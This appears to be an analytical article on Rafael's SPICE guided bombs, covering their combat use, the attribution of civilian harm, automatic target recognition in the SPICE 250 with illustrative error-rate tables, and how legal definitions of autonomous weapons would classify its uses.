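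The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's targets in Yemen included boats loaded with explosives in coastal harbours. It also reports that Israel used the SPICE 1000 and 250 against Iran in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026. Rafael told Greenberg that F-15s and F-16s had used the SPICE 1000 in the recent war against Iran. Rafael, as the manufacturer, has an interest in advertising combat use, but the Israeli air force has also released videos.

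One of those videos shows the view from the weapon until it hits the target. Such footage requires a datalink that sends the picture back before impact, so the weapon was probably a SPICE 250, which has a datalink as standard.

The SPICE 250 was still entering Israeli squadrons when war broke out. ynet reports that the air force sped up trials, approvals and training, and soon went from four bombs per sortie to 16. Rafael had to triple production. It had planned for F-16s to carry 16 since at least 2013, so the increase appears to have come from further air force testing and approval. ynet gives no production totals, so it is unclear how many bombs Rafael made.

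### Civilian harm

The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described the $320 million transfer as an attempt to reduce civilian casualties in Gaza. Better guidance can help because fewer bombs land on the wrong building. It may also let an air force use a smaller bomb, such as the SPICE 250 with its 75-kilogram warhead. But guidance does not reduce the blast of a 2,000-pound bomb, which can still kill people throughout the intended block of flats and in the houses next to it.

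There seems to be no reliable count of civilians killed by SPICE weapons. The Open Source Munitions Portal's entry on the SPICE 1000 gives no casualty figures, and death tolls for Gaza or Lebanon do not separate deaths by type of bomb. To connect deaths to SPICE, an investigator would have to trace a fragment to a particular strike, match that strike to casualty records and rule out other bombs dropped in the same attack. Israel also uses JDAM kits on similar bombs, so the size of a crater or the collapse of a building does not show that SPICE was used.

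Some accounts say that SPICE bombs hit the Al-Sharouk Tower in Gaza City in May 2021 and that seven people died, six Palestinians and one Syrian. The evidence for both the weapon and the death toll is weak. The Beirut photographs are good evidence of the weapon and the building, but they cannot show who was inside or nearby.

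## Target recognition in the SPICE 250 and the debate over autonomy

On 10 June 2019, Rafael announced that it had tested automatic target recognition (ATR) on the SPICE 250. ATR software detects objects in the seeker's image and classifies them by target type. It could let an air force use the weapon against vehicles, which move too often for a stored picture of the ground to help much. Whether ATR makes the SPICE 250 an autonomous weapon depends more on how precisely the crew has chosen a target before release than on the software.

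### From a stored place to a stored type

*Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) reproduces Rafael's description of an attack. The software learns the target's characteristics before the strike. In flight, the pilot selects a target type and assigns each weapon a target. The weapons glide towards the area using inertial navigation, and as they get close, the ATR software searches the seeker's image for the target. Each weapon then homes in on its "pre-defined target", either autonomously or with a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in or approves the engagement while the weapon is in flight.

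It is unclear whether the pilot allocates one particular vehicle that they have seen on a screen or a share of whatever vehicles of that type are in the area. The phrase "pre-defined target" suggests a particular vehicle, but Rafael did not specify, and much of the legal argument depends on which is meant.

Rafael describes its method as deep learning. Engineers generally do this by feeding labelled example images to a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts these values until the program's outputs mostly agree with the labels. The result is a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that the software treats as a match for a target. According to the defence news site C4ISRNET, the weapon also uses 3D models, which presumably help it recognise a vehicle from different angles.

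If missile launchers are driving along a road among buses and lorries, the stored picture used for scene matching shows the road but not the launchers, which will have moved on by the time the bomb arrives. ATR software instead stores what a launcher looks like, so it can pick the launchers out of the traffic anywhere in the seeker's view. C4ISRNET gives a similar example, in which the weapon separates a convoy from other vehicles that it has learned to ignore. The drawback is that many objects can belong to one type, so an abandoned launcher of the same model, or one belonging to a friendly army, would match just as well.

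Gideon Weiss, then a marketing executive at Rafael, told Hughes that the new software was "two leaps beyond ATA", or scene matching. The two may be less distinct than he suggested, since Rafael also states that ATR relies on scene-matching algorithms. In Egozi's *IAF employs Rafael’s weapon systems for precision strikes against Hamas*, a company source describes an algorithm that looks for "the matching pixels" of a vehicle. Rafael has not explained what the older scene matching and deep learning each do in ATR.

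### What the crew can change in flight

Weiss told C4ISRNET that the crew could use the SPICE 250's data link to abort the attack or choose another target until a few seconds before impact.

This gives the crew control, but only if someone has time to use it. Assuming the software recognises a vehicle from 5 kilometres away and the weapon flies at 250 metres per second, the crew has 20 seconds to check the picture. That may be enough for one weapon, but one person could hardly check the pictures from a full load of 16 in the same time. An enemy can also jam the radio link, and the published accounts do not explain whether the weapon continues its attack or breaks off if it loses the link.

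C4ISRNET asked whether the software would pick a secondary target if it could not find the one a person had chosen. Weiss replied that this was a matter of "user-defined policies and rules of engagement". The site added that a later upgrade might select a secondary target automatically if customers wanted it, which suggests that the 2019 version lacked the feature. Weiss also left it to users to define "target recognition probabilities", by which he presumably meant the confidence level required for the software to accept a match. This may be the most important setting in the weapon.

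Weiss said that recognition becomes more robust as the training data become more representative of the real target. The launch rack records video or still images from each weapon until impact, and Rafael planned to use such recordings for later training. Weiss argued that updates from this training had to keep ahead of the enemy's ability to hide or change its appearance. By this account, the software learns between missions, with no indication that the profile changes while a weapon is in the air.

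### "The first AI weapon"

Weiss called the SPICE 250 "the first AI weapon" in FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence*. Britain's Brimstone missile is a good test of that claim. According to CSIS, an American think tank, Brimstone entered service in 2005, and the Royal Air Force first fired it in combat in 2009. In one mode, the crew sets a search area in advance and the missile searches it for vehicles, then tracks and strikes them. Recognition algorithms evaluate detailed images from its radar seeker.

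Brimstone, a missile that could find vehicles by itself, was in service 14 years before Rafael's announcement. Its search mode also seems to leave more to the software than the attack Rafael describes, in which the pilot assigns a target to each weapon.

Weiss has a better case if "AI" means deep learning. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) date the growing use of deep learning in target recognition to the 2010s, after Brimstone entered service. But they also trace ATR to the 1960s and its first use of neural networks to the 1990s. The SPICE 250 may well have been among the first air-launched weapons to use deep learning on camera images, but that is a much narrower claim than Weiss's.

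### Error rates and use in combat

Weiss said flight tests had "proven the robustness" of the software and that it was "mature for delivery". He did not say how many tests Rafael had flown, against which vehicles, or in what surroundings. Neither Rafael's announcement nor Weiss's interviews give an error rate.

Other published figures do not show how often recognition software picks the wrong vehicle. The 95 per cent acquisition figure in Rafael's brochure is for scene matching with the two larger kits. CSIS reports a hit rate of over 98 per cent for Brimstone in Libya, but a hit rate does not measure recognition errors, and some versions of Brimstone can also follow a laser that a person points at the target.

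A useful test must report both how often the software recognises a real target and how often it mistakes something else for one. Even a low rate of mistakes matters when many other vehicles are nearby. The table uses invented rates to show this for the missile launchers on the road.

| Situation | Launchers recognised | Other vehicles mistaken for launchers | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
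| 1 launcher and 5 other vehicles in view; software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of others | 0.95 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 4 launchers and 200 other vehicles in a wide area; same software | 3.8 | 4 | 49% |
| Same wide area, stricter setting; software recognises 70% of launchers and mistakes 0.2% of others | 2.8 | 0.4 | 88% |

The same software gets about one match in ten wrong when the crew has directed the weapon to the right stretch of road, and about half wrong when the weapon searches a wide area. A stricter setting removes most of these errors but makes the weapon miss more launchers. It therefore matters that Rafael leaves the recognition probabilities to its customers.

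There is no good public evidence that anyone has used the recognition mode in combat. In about early 2020, FlightGlobal described the weapon as "not yet operational". Egozi reports that Israel has used SPICE weapons in huge numbers in Gaza and describes ATR, but does not say that any strike there relied on it. He also reports hits on moving targets in Syria, but these do not prove that ATR was used, partly because Rafael lists moving-target detection as a separate homing mode. The recordings from the launch racks would probably show whether the mode has been used in combat, and would also allow the Israeli air force to calculate error rates.

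### Three uses under three definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person activates it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) emphasizes that such a weapon uses a "generalized" target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon strikes when sensor data match the profile, so the user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit. "Locking on" to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous under this definition.

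The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, has similar wording. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the January 2023 version, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

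A third definition comes from the United Nations talks on conventional weapons, where states were working from a chair's draft dated 5 June 2026. The draft, which is not a treaty, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator intervening. A weapon can still be covered if people have set the characteristics of its targets beforehand, but not if the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

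The table shows how the wording of each definition applies to three ways of using the SPICE 250, assuming that nobody has to approve the attack after release.

| Use | Red Cross | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed building, which the weapon finds by scene matching | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| A vehicle that the pilot has identified | Probably not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
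| Any vehicle of a chosen type in an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Although the weapon flies the whole attack by itself, the building is the easy case because people have chosen the target and the software only has to find it.

The case of the identified vehicle is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. At an assumed average speed of 250 metres per second, a 100-kilometre glide takes 400 seconds, and a lorry moving at an assumed 50 kilometres an hour covers about 5.5 kilometres in that time. If the crew sends new positions over the data link, the weapon can arrive with the right lorry in view. If it loses the link, its software has only a general profile of that type of lorry to match, and it may strike a different lorry of the same model. The directive's definition depends on what users intend, so this would still be a semi-autonomous attack that went wrong. Under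 the ICRC's definition, a strike that depends only on a general profile looks much more like an autonomous one.

A convoy is also hard to classify. If the pilot picks out a convoy and lets each weapon find a launcher in it, the convoy is plausibly a "specific target group" under the directive and a "group of targets" under the UN draft. Under both, the attack would then count as one on targets that people had chosen. But if "the convoy" just means any launchers on a 30-kilometre stretch of road, the pilot has chosen only a type of target and an area. Neither definition gives a size at which a group stops being specific.

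Human involvement keeps a weapon from being autonomous only if the weapon needs a person's approval to strike. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an operator may supervise an autonomous weapon and keep the option to override it. A crew that can abort an area search by the SPICE 250, but does not have to approve the strike, is therefore using it as an autonomous weapon.

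### What counts as selecting a target

All three definitions rely on the word "select", and states have argued for years about what it covers. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains that it can mean both a person's choice of a target category and the machine's search for an example of it, or only the machine's search. In NATO practice, selection is a long process in which staff find possible targets, check them against the law, rank them and submit them for approval. A weapon such as the SPICE 250 could take over only the last part of that process.

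The wording of the UN draft has gone back and forth. In May 2025, it covered weapons that could "select and engage" a target. The December 2025 version added "identify" as a separate function, so a weapon must do more by itself to count as autonomous, and fewer weapons qualify. Some delegations wanted to keep existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles out of the definition. Others feared that a weapon would escape the rules if a person merely rubber-stamped the machine's proposals. A SPICE 250 crew with 20 seconds to approve a match could end up doing that. Sari would return to "select and engage", read broadly, and ask which tasks people perform and which they leave to the weapon.

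Unlike most legal writers, Sari discusses the SPICE 250 by name. He notes that the operator normally assigns each weapon a particular target, but the design does not permanently require this. He imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides the attack among them. This scenario is his own assumption, and Rafael has not claimed that the weapon can do it.

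He compares it with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on hostile radars. The Harpy recognises a radar by its emissions, which define it as a target. A camera-based weapon has to rely on visual features that its software has learned to associate with the target. These are less reliable because a civilian object can share some of them.

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. The ICRC holds that people must make this judgement, and that with an autonomous weapon they must assess every possible strike when they activate it. Sari replies that in an area search there is no specific object to verify at activation, so some of the checking must happen after release. He argues that the law allows a machine to do this if it is good enough. His reading of the law may be right, but without error rates nobody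 outside Rafael and its customers can tell whether the SPICE 250 would qualify. The disagreement hardly matters if the pilot has already identified the vehicle, because the pilot can then do most of the checking before release.

### Criticism and defence

An earlier PAX report, *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), came out five months after Rafael's announcement. It listed the "Spice guided missile" among Rafael's products and placed the company in the "high concern" group, along with 29 of the other 49 arms makers in the survey. Companies fell into this group if they worked on relevant technology and did not meaningfully explain how they kept weapons under human control. The rating is a fair criticism of Rafael's openness, but it does not show that the SPICE 250's software is unsafe.

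Slijper also warned that arms makers had long used "autonomous" as a selling point, and that many had begun to mention a "human in the loop" as public debate grew. Rafael's announcement uses both terms, and describes the whole SPICE family as autonomous, even the kits that only fly to a fixed target. Neither term helps much in judging how an air force will use the weapon.

Kayser and Pletsch, who discuss ATR in general, raise more technical objections. They argue that a broad target profile can include objects the user never meant to attack, especially if several profiles are active at once. Training can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In one well-known case, software trained to tell wolves from huskies learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf pictures contained it. A weapon trained mainly on images of launchers in desert training areas might make a similar mistake on a city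 street. Weiss concedes this risk in the point about representative data, but Rafael has not published how it tests for such mistakes.

Camouflage is another problem. Kayser and Pletsch describe a trial in which marines avoided detection by hiding in boxes or turning somersaults. An enemy might also use patterns that make the software mistake a civilian object for a military one. The frequent updates Weiss proposed should help against disguises Rafael has already seen, but they cannot do much about the first use of a new one.

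Kayser and Pletsch also worry that users could easily remove the human approval that most weapons with ATR still require. The SPICE 250 may not require that approval in the first place, since Rafael already offers homing with or without a human in the loop. Blanchard and Bruun, also writing about autonomous weapons in general, explain that a false identification can lead directly to a lethal strike.

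Rafael argues that precision and a small warhead assure "very low collateral damage". The small warhead should spare people near the target, but it would not protect the passengers of a bus that the weapon hit by mistake.

The human choice before release is a better argument. If the pilot has identified a particular launcher on an open road, the software has few chances to go wrong, and the crew may be able to stop the attack. ATR might even prevent some mistakes. If a bus has replaced the launcher, a weapon that needs a match could break off, while a bomb that steers only by coordinates would hit the bus. Whether the SPICE 250 would break off probably depends on how the customer has set it up.

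Area searches are much harder to justify where civilians are present. The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and it doubts that these weapons can lawfully attack objects that are military only because of how they are used. A missile launcher is military by nature, but an ordinary lorry carrying ammunition looks the same as one carrying food, so a system trained on images of the outside cannot distinguish them.
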